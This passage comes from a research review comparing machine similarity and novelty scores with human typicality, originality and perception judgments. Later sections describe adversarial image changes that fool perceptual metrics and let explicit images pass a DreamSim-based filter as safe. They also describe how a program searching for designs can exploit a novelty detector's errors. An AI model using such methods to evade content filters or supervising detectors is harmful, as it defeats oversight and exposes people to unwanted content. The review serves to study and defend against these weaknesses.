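Tuning helped most on tasks that depended on layout, number or individual appearance. Object-counting errors fell in 35 of 36 comparisons. In a search for photographs of the same item of clothing, the combination of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP ranked a correct match first 23.4% of the time, up from 13.5%. The networks also usually got better at estimating depth and at marking which pixels belong to which object. Using them to select the examples shown to a multimodal model before it classified an image improved that model's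 answers.

After fine-tuning, classification accuracy on seven sets of natural images fell in 35 of 42 comparisons, and OpenCLIP became less accurate on all seven sets. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that images can look alike and still belong to different classes, so tuning on appearance may blur distinctions that a classifier needs.

Sundaram and colleagues also checked whether triplets from other sources would work as well, by tuning on equal numbers of them. Distorted patches from BAPPS and triplets made from ImageNet's labels had little effect on counting and clothing search, while THINGS triplets made both worse. The THINGS result doesn't contradict the AligNet results, because they tuned directly on the THINGS choices, which AligNet avoids, and tested skills that have little to do with broad categories. Even with NIGHTS, performance on the clothing search began to decline after about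 1,000 training steps, although it stayed above that of the original network.

Sundaram and colleagues did not test anomaly detection either. Their results suggest that a detector's designer would have to choose which human similarity judgments to fine-tune on according to the anomalies expected. Features tuned on NIGHTS might help to find a photograph with more horses than usual, while AligNet's features seem better suited to finding a photograph of a truck among photographs of horses.

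*Beginning with You* (2025) reverses the usual order of training by taking a CLIP network's image encoder through the NIGHTS triplets 32 times before any training on captions. According to the paper's subtitle, this "Improves Vision-Language Representation and Alignment". The approach is attractive because later training can build on human judgments, whereas fitting an already trained network to them partly overwrites its older skills. But caption training can also overwrite what the network learned from the judgments, and better matching of images with captions would not show that the network judges novelty as people do.

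### Predicting how people learn

If tuned features are closer to people's own, they should also predict what people do in other tasks. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2023) tested this with 86 networks and two learning games.

In one game, 91 people gave pictures of objects to two dinosaurs with opposite tastes and had to learn from feedback what each dinosaur wanted. For some participants, one dinosaur wanted metallic things and the other didn't. In the other game, 82 people repeatedly chose between two pictures to earn rewards that depended on a similar hidden property. No picture appeared twice, so people had to generalise from the start. The researchers trained a simple linear model on each network's features, using the same sequence of pictures and feedback that each person saw, and checked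 how well the model predicted that person's next choice.

CLIP networks predicted people's answers best. Several predicted them better than the property that determined the right answers did, so they captured some of people's mistakes. Larger networks also did better (correlation 0.48), unlike in the odd-one-out surveys.

Three sets of human-aligned networks were not consistently better than their originals at modeling the people who played the games. They included gLocal features and networks trained by Harmonization, a method that makes a classifier rely on the parts of an image that people find important. On average, both of these did improve accuracy in the games.

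The setting should have favoured gLocal, because the hidden properties were dimensions other researchers had derived from the THINGS choices, and gLocal learned from the same kind of choices. That may explain its higher accuracy, and it makes the lack of a consistent gain in predicting people more informative. Something similar could easily happen in novelty detection, where a tuned network might find more of the labelled anomalies without agreeing better with people about which items are strange.

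### When lower novelty scores are an improvement

The BREEDS results show that AligNet makes networks better at extending a category to members they have not seen. A detector with such features would probably give lower novelty scores to unfamiliar dog breeds. This is an improvement when people would find the breed ordinary.

Suppose the reference set contains Dalmatians and schnauzers, and the detector flags anything that scores above 2. An ordinary poodle scores 2.4 and a poodle with six legs scores 2.6, so the detector flags both. If tuning shrinks all distances between dogs by a quarter, the scores fall to 1.8 and 1.95, and the detector accepts both. People would accept the ordinary poodle and flag the one with six legs, so tuning corrects one error and introduces another.

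An engineer could lower the threshold to 1.9 and separate the two again, because a uniform change preserves their order. But real tuning will not be uniform, and it could move the six-legged poodle more or less than the ordinary one. Classification accuracy can't show which, because a classifier is right to call both animals dogs. People would also call both dogs, but they would still find the six-legged one strange. To find out whether tuning preserves that difference, researchers need human judgments about odd members of familiar categories, which neither THINGS nor NIGHTS was designed to collect.

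## Machine novelty scores compared with people's ratings of typicality and novelty

Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people how typical items are of familiar categories, meaning how good an example each item is. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and people are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird. If the members of a category form the reference set, novelty scores should be higher for the members that people find atypical, and several research groups have tested this. Others have compared machine scores with people's judgments of originality.

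An atypical item is not necessarily strange. Penguins are atypical birds, but nearly everyone knows what they look like. Strangeness depends on everything a person has seen, whereas typicality depends mainly on the rest of the category. Typicality ratings still test a novelty detector more closely than category labels do, because they rank the members of a category.

### Photographs of bananas, mugs and teapots

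*Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images* (Lake, Zaremba and colleagues, 2015) reports people's ratings of 128 photographs, 16 from each of eight everyday categories. Thirty people looked at all the photographs in a category, then rated from 1 to 7 how well each one fitted their idea of the category. The machine score was the probability that a classifier gave to the correct category. The table lists the rank correlations between these probabilities and the average human ratings. The first three columns are for image classifiers from the early 2010s. SIFT is an older method that counts small patterns in an image and does not learn its own features.

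| Category | OverFeat | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | SIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Bathtub | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Coffee mug | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Envelope | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Pillow | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Soap dispenser | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Table lamp | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Teapot | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.07 | −0.23 |
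| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

When Lake and colleagues split the raters into two halves, the halves' ratings correlated at 0.92 on average, so the classifiers matched people much less closely than groups of people matched each other. With only 16 photographs per category, each figure in the table could easily be off by 0.2. Every method did badly on the teapots, but this may be due to the particular photographs, since all the methods were tested on the same 16.

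The researchers also tried a score based on distance instead of probability. They averaged a network's features over 1,300 training photographs of each category and measured the cosine distance from this average to each new photograph. With features from the last layer, OverFeat and AlexNet again reached 0.67, and earlier layers did worse. This is the distance-to-the-average score described at the start. It can therefore order photographs of mugs or lamps roughly as people do, even when the networks have been trained only on category labels and not on human similarity judgments.

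The choice of photographs probably helped the machine scores match people's ratings. Lake and colleagues picked the photographs to cover as wide a range as possible, and large differences are easier to rank than small ones. Ranking a thousand ordinary mugs would be harder for a detector.

Some of the disagreements have identifiable causes. People gave their best ratings to yellow bananas without spots, while OverFeat scored a greenish plantain and a spotted banana about as highly. Lake and colleagues suggest that people compare a banana with an ideal one, although most real bananas are imperfect. A score based on the average banana can't reproduce this preference and might even rate a flawless banana as unusual. People also rated plain bed pillows above decorative ones, while OverFeat did the reverse, possibly because the ImageNet training photographs include few bed pillows. If so, better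 features would not fix the problem, because it comes from the reference set.

### Average or neighbours?

Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, tested newer networks on many more categories. They reused an experiment in which about 30 people per category looked at five photographs and chose the most and the least typical. After dropping categories with doubtful photographs, they had 785. They took features from five vision transformers, a type of large image network, and combined each with three rules:

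- The prototype rule counts a photograph as typical if it lies close to the average of its category.
- The exemplar rule counts it as typical if many members of the category lie nearby.
- The decision-bound rule uses the score of a trained classifier, which can be highest for extreme examples.

The first rule measures distance to the average, and the second is closely related to the nearest-neighbour score. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched both of a person's choices, so guessing would succeed 5% of the time. The noise ceiling was 32.75%. The best of the 15 combinations, the prototype rule with a network trained on ImageNet labels, reached 15.3%, a little over a third of the way from guessing to the ceiling. That network had an advantage because its training photographs came from the same collection as the category members.

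No combination was significantly better than all the others. On CIFAR10, nearest neighbours detected images from other categories better than distance to the average did, but they showed no similar advantage in predicting these human choices. The classifier rule was the best at naming the category but not at predicting which examples people find typical. CLIP did not come first either, although related models did well in the surveys of similarity judgments.

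Although the models nearly tied, they make different predictions. When Inbar and Golan simulated choices from each model in turn, only the model that had produced the choices reached the ceiling. All of the models fail to predict much of what people do.

The 15.3% can't be compared directly with the correlations of about 0.67 that Lake and colleagues found. Those correlations used ratings averaged over 30 people, which removes most of the disagreement between individuals, whereas Inbar and Golan predicted individual choices. Inbar and Golan's participants also had to choose among photographs that had not been selected to cover the widest possible range.

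Distance is also related to how fast people categorise. In *Modeling typicality in human action perception with CLIP representations*, people saw a photograph of someone biking, cooking, dressing, eating or playing golf for 0.3 seconds and said whether a word matched it. A photograph's distance from the average CLIP features for its action reliably predicted their reaction times, and so did its distance from the features of the word. People usually categorise typical examples faster, but a cluttered picture could also slow them down.

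### Typical birds and typical fruits

Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, tested whether networks order the kinds of thing in a category, such as kinds of bird, by typicality as people do. Their human data came from 250 people who had 30 seconds per category to write down as many members as they could. A member's typicality was the share of people who named it. The researchers chose 27 categories whose members are easy to picture.

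For language models, they computed the cosine between the vector for each word, such as "robin", and the average vector for all members of the category. For image networks, they averaged the features of at least 20 photographs of each member, after removing the background in most categories. The table gives the rank correlation with human typicality for some of the models, averaged over the categories.

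| Model | Input | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, a small language model | words | 0.43 |
| GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014 | words | 0.42 |
| CLIP | words | 0.41 |
| word2vec, an older set of word vectors | words | 0.22 |
| XLNet, a language model | words | 0.09 |
| CLIP | photographs | 0.27 |
| ViT-Huge, a large image classifier | photographs | 0.15 |
| AlexNet | photographs | 0.14 |
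| Inception v3, an image classifier | photographs | 0.01 |

AlexNet's correlation was 0.67 for individual photographs in the earlier study and 0.14 here. One reason may be that people consider a robin typical partly because of what they know about birds, such as how they live and how often one sees them, and photographs on a white background omit most of this. The human measure here is also different. It is how often people name something, which depends on how quickly the word comes to mind, so a penguin could score well because it is memorable. Text contains information about which words are common, and this may explain some of the language models' advantage.

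The correlation depends heavily on the choice of photographs. With a single random photograph of each bird, the correlation for the classifier VGG-19 ranged from −0.25 to 0.47 over 100 attempts and averaged 0.09. With features averaged across photographs, it was 0.24. A detector that processes one photograph at a time has to use the noisier features from a single photograph.

Vemuri and colleagues report a higher correlation, 0.50, for MiniLM and AlexNet combined. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they fitted the weights of the two scores separately for each category and, it appears, measured the correlation on the same items. As they note, an extra predictor never makes a fit worse. AlexNet's correlations also vary so much between categories that about a quarter of them are probably negative, and in those categories a negative weight would make its score appear to predict people's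 ratings correctly.

Other researchers have measured a language model's probabilities instead of its distances. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text? (2021)* reports that typicality moderately influenced the models' answers to questions about categories. In *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models (2023)*, the experimenters changed only the item in a prompt and recorded the probability of the category word. The probability rose with typicality in nearly all the categories for every model, though the strength of the effect varied a good deal by category. Models that fill in missing words were also less certain about untypical items, but models that predict the next word were more certain about them. A detector that flags whatever a model is uncertain about could therefore work with the first type of model and fail with the second.

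Gupta, Haarer and colleagues note in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* that studies of typicality in language models have concentrated on English text and English speakers. A breakfast food that is typical for speakers of one language may be unusual for speakers of another, so typicality scores, like similarity scores, require choosing a population.

### Do human similarity judgments help to predict typicality?

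Zheng and colleagues compared SPoSE, whose coordinates come entirely from people's odd-one-out choices, with two sets of vectors derived from text. For each of nine categories with at least 25 objects, they averaged the objects' vectors and took the dot product of each object's vector with that average. The human typicality scores combined several published sets of typicality ratings and naming frequencies. The table also gives each method's correlation with people's similarity judgments for 48 other objects.

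| Vectors | Dimensions | Similarity | Typicality (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPoSE, from human choices | 49 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Synset vectors, from text | 300 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Synset vectors, from text | 50 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| NNSE vectors, from text | 2,500 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| NNSE vectors, from text | 50 | 0.01 | −0.25 |

SPoSE predicted similarity far better than the large text vectors but had no advantage on typicality, as would be expected if agreement on similarity did not carry over to novelty. SPoSE did better on both when compared with text vectors of about 50 dimensions, so learning from human choices seems to capture the relevant information in fewer dimensions. That may matter little for a novelty detector, which can use as many dimensions as a network supplies.

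There are reasons not to read too much into this. The typicality ratings included naming frequencies, which may favour vectors made from text. Nine categories are also few, and the SPoSE correlations varied widely between them:

| Category | Correlation | Category | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 0.69 | Furniture | 0.43 |
| Vehicle | 0.67 | Body part | 0.42 |
| Clothing | 0.66 | Tool | 0.34 |
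| Vegetable | 0.62 | Animal | −0.14 |
| Fruit | 0.55 | | |

Only the five in the left-hand column were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The dot product may also have worsened the results for some categories, because it can give a high score to an object with large values, however far the object lies from the centre. Suppose the centre of a category is at (2, 0), one object lies there, and another lies at (4, 0). Their dot products with the centre are 4 and 8, so the second object counts as more typical. By distance, the first object is more typical, because it lies at the centre and the second lies 2 away. A novelty detector based on distance could therefore order the same objects differently.

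Similarity judgments can predict typicality much better when people compare members of the same category, because typicality depends on those comparisons. Lake and colleagues cite earlier psychological work in which human ratings of features or similarity usually predicted typicality with correlations above 0.80. Comparisons within a category are rare among SPoSE's odd-one-out choices, so alignment might help more if people compared robins with penguins instead of with spanners.

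Fitting features to typicality itself has not worked so far. Inbar and Golan reweighted their networks' features to match people's choices of the most and least typical photographs, but the gains disappeared on new data. They suspect that five photographs per category are too few. *THINGSplus* is a larger resource, with consistent typicality ratings for kinds of object in 53 THINGS categories. An experimenter could measure each object's distance from its category's centre in a network's original features and again after applying gLocal or AligNet, then check which distances agree better with the ratings. Because those methods learned from choices about the same objects, the experimenter should leave some objects out of training and test on those.

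### When people can't recognise an image

Damaged photographs test a different human reaction. The scale of distortion by Xu and colleagues, introduced earlier, uses recognition accuracy in place of ratings. People assigned distorted photographs to one of 16 categories, with four participants for each of the 65 conditions. The score for a condition is

Δ = (l̄_d − l̄_u) / s_u

where l̄_d is the average accuracy on distorted images and l̄_u the average on undistorted ones, both after a logit transform, and s_u is the standard deviation for the undistorted images. The logit of an accuracy p is log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. If accuracy fell from 95% to 70% and s_u were 0.5, the score would be (0.85 − 2.94)/0.5, or about −4.2.

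The images fell into four groups by score. The mildest group contained clear or barely altered images, and in the most extreme group people did no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues used the two groups in between to compare people's errors with those of networks. Under moderate distortion, people tended to fail on the same images and often gave the same wrong answer, but their errors had less in common when the distortion was severe.

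The networks' agreement with people also changed with the severity of the distortion. Older convolutional networks made more humanlike errors than vision transformers under moderate distortion, but less humanlike ones under severe distortion. Networks trained on images and text agreed well with people in both ranges, though none agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. A network that agrees with people on nearly ordinary images may therefore stop agreeing on more unusual ones, where a novelty detector matters most.

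These results are about recognition. An image can be easy to recognize and still look strange, as with the clear photograph of a six-legged dog described earlier. Xu and colleagues did not compute novelty scores or ask whether an image looked strange.

### Originality in text

For machine-written text, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define novelty as

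novelty(y) = min over d of (1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d)))

where y is the text, φ turns a passage into a vector, and d runs over the whole collection of text on which the language model trained. This is a nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and an enormous reference set. Davydov and colleagues applied it to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models with public training data.

Their program finds the 100 passages whose vectors are most similar to the text, and a second model compares them with the text in more detail. Even new text by people resembles something in the training data, so the researchers divide the resulting similarity by the typical similarity for human-written text outside the training data. A result of 1 means the machine's text is about as close to the training data as new human text is, and lower values mean more novelty.

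A check of the score against human intuition used 149 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The base version of a SmolLM2 model, which only continues text, and a version trained further to follow instructions had both answered all of them correctly. One person saw each pair of answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and chose the more novel or creative one. The choice matched the score in 124 of the 149 pairs (83.22%).

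With so few pairs, the true agreement rate could be about six points higher or lower, and with only one labeller there is no noise ceiling. A bigger problem is that every pair compared a base model's answer with an instruction-tuned model's answer. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base model wrote only that it is not harmful, which scored 4.88. The instruction-tuned model wrote two sentences about blockages and existing health conditions, which scored 0.51. If the instruction-tuned model's answers were usually longer and more detailed, a rule that always picked the longer answer might have agreed with the labeller just as often. The experiment shows that the score can separate two styles of answer as a person does, but it gives little evidence that the score can rank answers within one style.

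Another example shows how the score's reference set differs from what people have read. When asked how many people were in its family, the instruction-tuned model apologised and said that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. This reply scored 0.52 for novelty, nearly as high as the answer about gum. Davydov and colleagues explain that the model learned such replies in its later training, which the reference set does not include. People who use chatbots regularly, however, will have read the same apology many times.

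The score also rises for nonsense, which resembles nothing in the training data. This is appropriate for a novelty detector but a flaw in a measure of originality, because people who call an answer original usually mean that it also makes sense. In samples of 50 texts written without a prompt, the researchers judged between zero and eight to be incoherent, depending on the model, and removing these hardly changed the overall results.

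### Originality in images

In *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, Haviv, Sarfaty and colleagues (2024) estimate an image's originality from how many invented "words" Stable Diffusion needs to reproduce it, on the assumption that more original images need more words. Each word is a list of numbers found by searching for ones that reproduce the image. They allow between one and five words, generate 20 images from them, and use DreamSim to measure how far the results are from the given image.

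They first tested the idea on pictures of simple shapes, using a generator whose training data they controlled. They used 20 pictures each of shapes that were common in the training data, rare in it, or absent from it. One word was enough for most pictures with common shapes. Rare shapes typically needed two or three words, and unseen shapes four or five.

A human expert sorted real images of houses, artworks, animals, sports and people into common and original ones. Haviv and colleagues show one main example of each type for every subject. With a single word, the average DreamSim distance was 0.34 for the five common examples and 0.68 for the five original ones. With five words, the average for the original examples fell to 0.44, which was still higher than the common examples' average with one word. These averages agree with the expert's sorting, but the researchers report no correlation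 for the whole set, and ten examples are too few to show how often the score and the expert would disagree.

The paper's own example also shows that familiarity is a poor measure of originality in the everyday sense. Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* needs only one word, presumably because the generator was trained on many copies of it. Most people would call the painting highly original, but seeing it again would not surprise them. The word count reflects this lack of surprise, so it is more promising as a measure of novelty than of artistic originality.

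### Familiar parts in a strange combination

An image can also be strange when every part of it is familiar, such as a picture of a horse in a bathroom. Whether distance reflects this strangeness depends on both the features and the rule.

Suppose a network has four features, which record the presence of a horse, a field, a bathtub and a bathroom. The reference set contains a horse in a field, at (1, 1, 0, 0), and a bathtub in a bathroom, at (0, 0, 1, 1). An image of a horse in a bathroom is at (1, 0, 0, 1). Its distance to either reference image is 1.41, so a nearest-neighbour score will flag it. But the average of the reference set is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and all three images are 1 away from that, so a detector that measures distance to the average can't distinguish the strange image from the normal ones.

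Even the nearest-neighbour score depends on how much weight the background has. If the numbers for the field and the bathroom are divided by five, the distance between the horse in the bathroom and the horse in the field falls from 1.41 to 0.28, which may be less than the usual distance between two photographs of horses. Training a network on similarity judgments that mostly concern the main object could reduce the background's weight like this. Training it on judgments about where things belong, like those Kim and colleagues collected, might preserve that weight.

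The distance approach is most reliable when an unusual item has something the reference items lack, as an oddly shaped mug does. It is less reliable when the item breaks a rule, because the reference set may contain all of the item's parts. A six-legged dog, for example, will be far from ordinary dogs only if the features record the number of legs.

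## Images built to separate machine similarity from human similarity

Most of the images in the studies described so far were chosen without reference to the network being tested. A design system supervised by a novelty detector, however, keeps only what the detector accepts. The detector and people may therefore disagree about the system's outputs, even if they rarely disagree about ordinary photographs.

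### Why a search for low scores finds errors

Suppose people would give every ordinary item a novelty score of 1 and every strange item a 6. A detector's scores differ from these values by random errors with a standard deviation of 1, and it flags anything above 3. Its AUROC is 99.98%, and it accepts about one strange item in 740. A program then generates strange designs until the detector accepts one. The chance of success is 74% after 1,000 designs and 99.9% after 5,000. The accepted design is as strange as the others, and the detector accepts it only because its error on that design happened to be large and negative.

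A program that searches for the cheapest design the detector accepts will tend to find the tiny screwdrivers if the detector ever wrongly accepts them, even if nobody meant the program to deceive anyone. Real searches are also much faster than random trials, since a program with access to the network can calculate which small changes lower the score most. The error bound for novelty scores still holds, but e now has to cover everything the program can produce.

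Agreement on ordinary photographs is little evidence of agreement on unusual ones, as the fur-covered teacup showed. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes a hypothetical network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, because owners use phones and wildlife photographers use professional equipment. The network would match people's answers on typical photographs but would classify a lion photographed with a phone as a pet.

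A search can find two kinds of error. In an invisible change, the picture looks the same to people but the network's features for it change a lot. In a false match, the features stay nearly the same while the picture turns into something people find bizarre. A network that resists one kind of error can still be prone to the other.

### Invisible changes to LPIPS and DreamSim

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested whether invisible changes could reverse a metric's choice between two altered copies of an image. They used the 12,227 BAPPS triplets on which all five people had picked the same copy. A program then adjusted that copy slightly to try to make the metric prefer the other one. The last two columns give the share of initially correct choices that the program reversed by changing many pixels a little and by changing a single pixel, respectively.

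| Metric | Agreement before (%) | Reversed, many pixels (%) | Reversed, one pixel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 79.7 | 24 | 43 |
| SSIM | 80.8 | 54 | 18 |
| DISTS | 91.3 | 21 | 67 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4 | 78 | 82 |

LPIPS agreed with people most often, but its judgments were the easiest to reverse. DISTS was nearly as accurate and much harder to reverse with small changes to many pixels, so an accurate metric need not be as easy to reverse as LPIPS. For LPIPS, the successful changes to many pixels averaged about 1.3 steps on a brightness scale of 255. Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that people would not notice these changes, but did not test this with participants. A single pixel also makes up a larger part of such small patches than of a photograph.

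Images built to mislead LPIPS sometimes misled other metrics too, although the program that made the images had no access to those metrics. The 2,726 images, made by shifting pixels slightly, reversed between 2% and 31% of the other metrics' correct choices.

*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) tested DreamSim on 500 random ImageNet photographs by searching for small changes that moved each one's features as far as possible. The changes raised the average distance between a photograph and its altered copy from 0 to about 0.6, which is as large as the distance between photographs of quite different things. Each change had a length of at most 1, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, which run from 0 to 1. A change of length 1 spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels alters each value by about two thirds of one brightness step.

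Although DreamSim combines three networks, its agreement with people on NIGHTS fell just as sharply, from 96.2% on the original images to 46.3% after changes of length 0.5, 16.7% at length 1 and 0.9% at length 2. Random guessing would score 50%, so the search was steering DreamSim to the wrong answers.

A detector based on these distances could flag an ordinary photograph. It could also give a strange image a low score, which is the error that matters for a system under supervision. Ghildyal and Liu showed that this second error is possible, using triplets made up of an original image and two distorted copies. They altered the copy that people had found less similar to the original. In 60% of the triplets where LPIPS had matched human judgment, they could make that copy the closer one by LPIPS distance.

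Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing a novelty detector in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They built a filter for pornographic images that gives each new picture the label of its nearest neighbour among 1,500 reference images, 500 each of safe, explicit and borderline content. With DreamSim's features, the filter labelled 95.6% of explicit images correctly. When a program changed each pixel value in those images by at most 8 brightness steps, the filter labelled 5.4% correctly and called 84.0% safe. The program had access to the DreamSim network but not to the filter's reference images, so keeping a reference set secret offers little protection.

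### Metamers: different pictures with the same features

Two physically different stimuli are metamers for a system if it responds to both in the same way. For example, a mixture of red and green light on a screen can look the same to people as pure yellow light. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) constructed metamers for networks by recording a network's activations at one layer for a natural image, then adjusting random noise until it produced nearly the same activations. If the network discards only what human perception discards, people should still recognise the resulting image.

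Groups of about 20 people sorted these images into 16 categories. For ten networks trained to recognise objects, five of them on especially large datasets, metamers from early layers looked much like the original. People recognised fewer of the metamers from later layers and were close to guessing on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. The networks still put them in the original's category. Results were similar for networks trained without labels, networks trained to rely less on texture, and speech networks, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

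A metamer made from a last-layer feature vector is an extreme case of a false match. If the original photograph of a horse is in a detector's reference set, the distance from the metamer to that photograph is close to zero. A detector that uses only the nearest neighbour would therefore give the metamer, which looks like a patch of static, a novelty score close to zero. Feather and colleagues did not compute novelty scores, but this result follows from how they made the images.

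Other networks usually failed to recognise these metamers too, and the ones they did recognise were mostly those that people could. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems specific to that network. This suggests using several networks and taking the highest novelty score, so that a novel image would be missed only if every network gave it a low score. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) partly supports this. Metamers built for several networks at once were easier to recognise, but some combinations of transformers produced images that looked natural and were still hard to recognise.

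People may have false matches of their own. These are hard to find because an experimenter can't calculate through someone's brain how to adjust an image, but *MAME* describes a search for metamers that uses people's perceptual responses as feedback. Feather and colleagues doubt that every system that recognises things must have such peculiarities, because several changes to training or design greatly reduced them in networks.

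### Controversial stimuli: images on which two networks disagree

Golan and colleagues build images that network A assigns to one category and network B to another. Their program scores each image by the smaller of the two probabilities and tries to raise that score. If A gives 90% to "3" and B gives 80% to "7", the image scores 0.8. People's judgments of the image can't match both networks, so at least one network must fail to predict them.

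One experiment used nine programs that read handwritten digits and, for each of the 36 possible pairs, generated images designed to make the two programs disagree. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and in 100 ordinary ones. When both programs were standard classifiers, the images were usually meaningless to people, even though the programs confidently classified them as different digits, such as a 3 and a 7. One classifier that had also been trained on images without digits still classified meaningless patterns as digits. Training a detector on examples of abnormal images may likewise fail to prepare it for those that a search produces.

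A generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like instead of only how to tell digits apart, best predicted people's ratings. But the standard classifiers did better on the ordinary digits alone, so testing only on those digits would have meant picking the wrong program for unusual images. A second experiment, with seven networks and small colour photographs, also favoured a partly generative network, but its lead disappeared when only the constructed images were counted. No program reached the noise ceiling in either experiment.

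### What newer networks have changed

Adversarial training can make a network more resistant to invisible changes in an image. A program alters the training images to mislead the network, which learns to give the right answer anyway. Feather and colleagues found that this training also made metamers easier for people to recognise, while training with random changes of the same size did not. But metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more resistant ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31).

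Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, including two transformers, on controversial stimuli, which are images built to make networks disagree. Earlier images of this kind were often unrecognisable, so the team searched only among pictures that an image generator could produce, all of which contained something like an object. They made 1,008 pictures, and ten people chose between two categories for each.

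Each classifier matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures built to separate it from another network. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice at least 85% of the time. The average over the four networks had to be about 50%, because whenever one network of a pair matches a person, the other doesn't. A single network could still have scored much higher, but none did. In a simulation, a network that categorised as people do scored at least 85.5% on such pictures, which lowered its rivals' scores.

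Pictures aimed at other networks give a fairer idea of the general gap. On these pictures, 17 further adversarially trained classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between people. Larger networks did not agree with people more closely, and neither did networks that were more resistant to invisible changes. Newer training has therefore narrowed the gap but not closed it, and disagreement is greatest on pictures aimed at the network being tested. All 21 networks are ImageNet classifiers, so the experiment does not provide direct evidence about large multimodal models. Participants also did not rate how strange the pictures looked.

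### Three repairs and what they cost

R-LPIPS, LipSim and a group of retrained CLIP networks all aim to make perceptual distances more stable. Croce and colleagues compared them on the same triplets, before and after altering the reference image by at most 4 brightness steps per value. The figures are percentages of agreement with people:

| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, altered | BAPPS | BAPPS, altered |
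|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| Robust CLIP | 90.6 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3 | 85.6 | 74.9 | 30.2 |

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) applied adversarial training to LPIPS in *R-LPIPS*, refitting the metric to BAPPS while a program altered one copy in each triplet to mislead it. The method addresses only invisible changes. Average agreement with people over the six BAPPS test sets fell slightly, from 69.8% to 69.2%, with most of the drop coming from traditional defects such as blur and noise. In the researchers' own tests with altered copies, R-LPIPS averaged 62.4% and LPIPS 59.9%. A stronger search brought R-LPIPS down to 7.0% with smaller changes, which suggests that its resistance is fragile.

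LipSim is a network trained to copy DreamSim's features, which it then scales to length 1. Its layers are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that a layer's output never moves further than its input. This guarantees that changing an image by an amount of length δ changes its LipSim distance to any other image by at most δ, a limit called a Lipschitz bound. Suppose a picture of a six-legged dog has a novelty score of 0.40, averaged over its nearest reference images, and the detector flags anything above 0.30. No change of length 0.05 can bring the score below 0.35, so the detector will still flag the picture.

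The guarantee is useful only for very small changes. An invisible change can easily have a length of 1, and the guarantee then allows the score to fall by 1, which is too much to offer useful protection. One version of LipSim agreed with people on 82.9% of NIGHTS triplets. It was guaranteed to give the right answer on 66.4% of triplets for changes up to length 0.14, but on only 23.5% for changes up to length 0.42. LipSim resists changes better in practice than the guarantee implies. Changes of length 2 reduced another version's agreement with people from 85.6% to 72.2%, while they reduced DreamSim's to 0.9%. This resistance lowers agreement with people on unaltered images by about ten points.

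A Lipschitz bound also does not prevent false matches. It limits how far the features can move when an image changes slightly, but does not require them to move when the image changes completely. A network that gave every image the same features would satisfy the bound and falsely match every pair of dissimilar images.

The robust CLIP metrics best preserve agreement with people. Croce and colleagues retrained CLIP so that its features for an altered image stayed close to the original network's features for the unaltered one. Agreement with people rose on both sets of triplets, perhaps because the training suppresses details that people don't notice. In the pornography filter, the retrained network correctly labelled 92.2% of explicit images before alteration and 75.0% after it. The retrained network is less accurate than the original at classifying ordinary images. Further tuning on NIGHTS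 reduced the share of safe images that the filter labelled correctly from 88.6% to 78.4%.

Robust CLIP mainly protects against image changes that people can't see, but it may also reduce false matches. Croce and colleagues started from a plain grey image and adjusted it until its features resembled those of a given photograph. The result was noise with the original CLIP and a recognisable picture of the right subject with robust CLIP. This is close to a metamer test, and the result fits what Feather and colleagues found for other adversarially trained networks. But Croce and colleagues showed examples and did not measure how often people could recognise the results. Starting from grey also produces only some of the possible matches, and a program searching for cheap or useful designs might find others.
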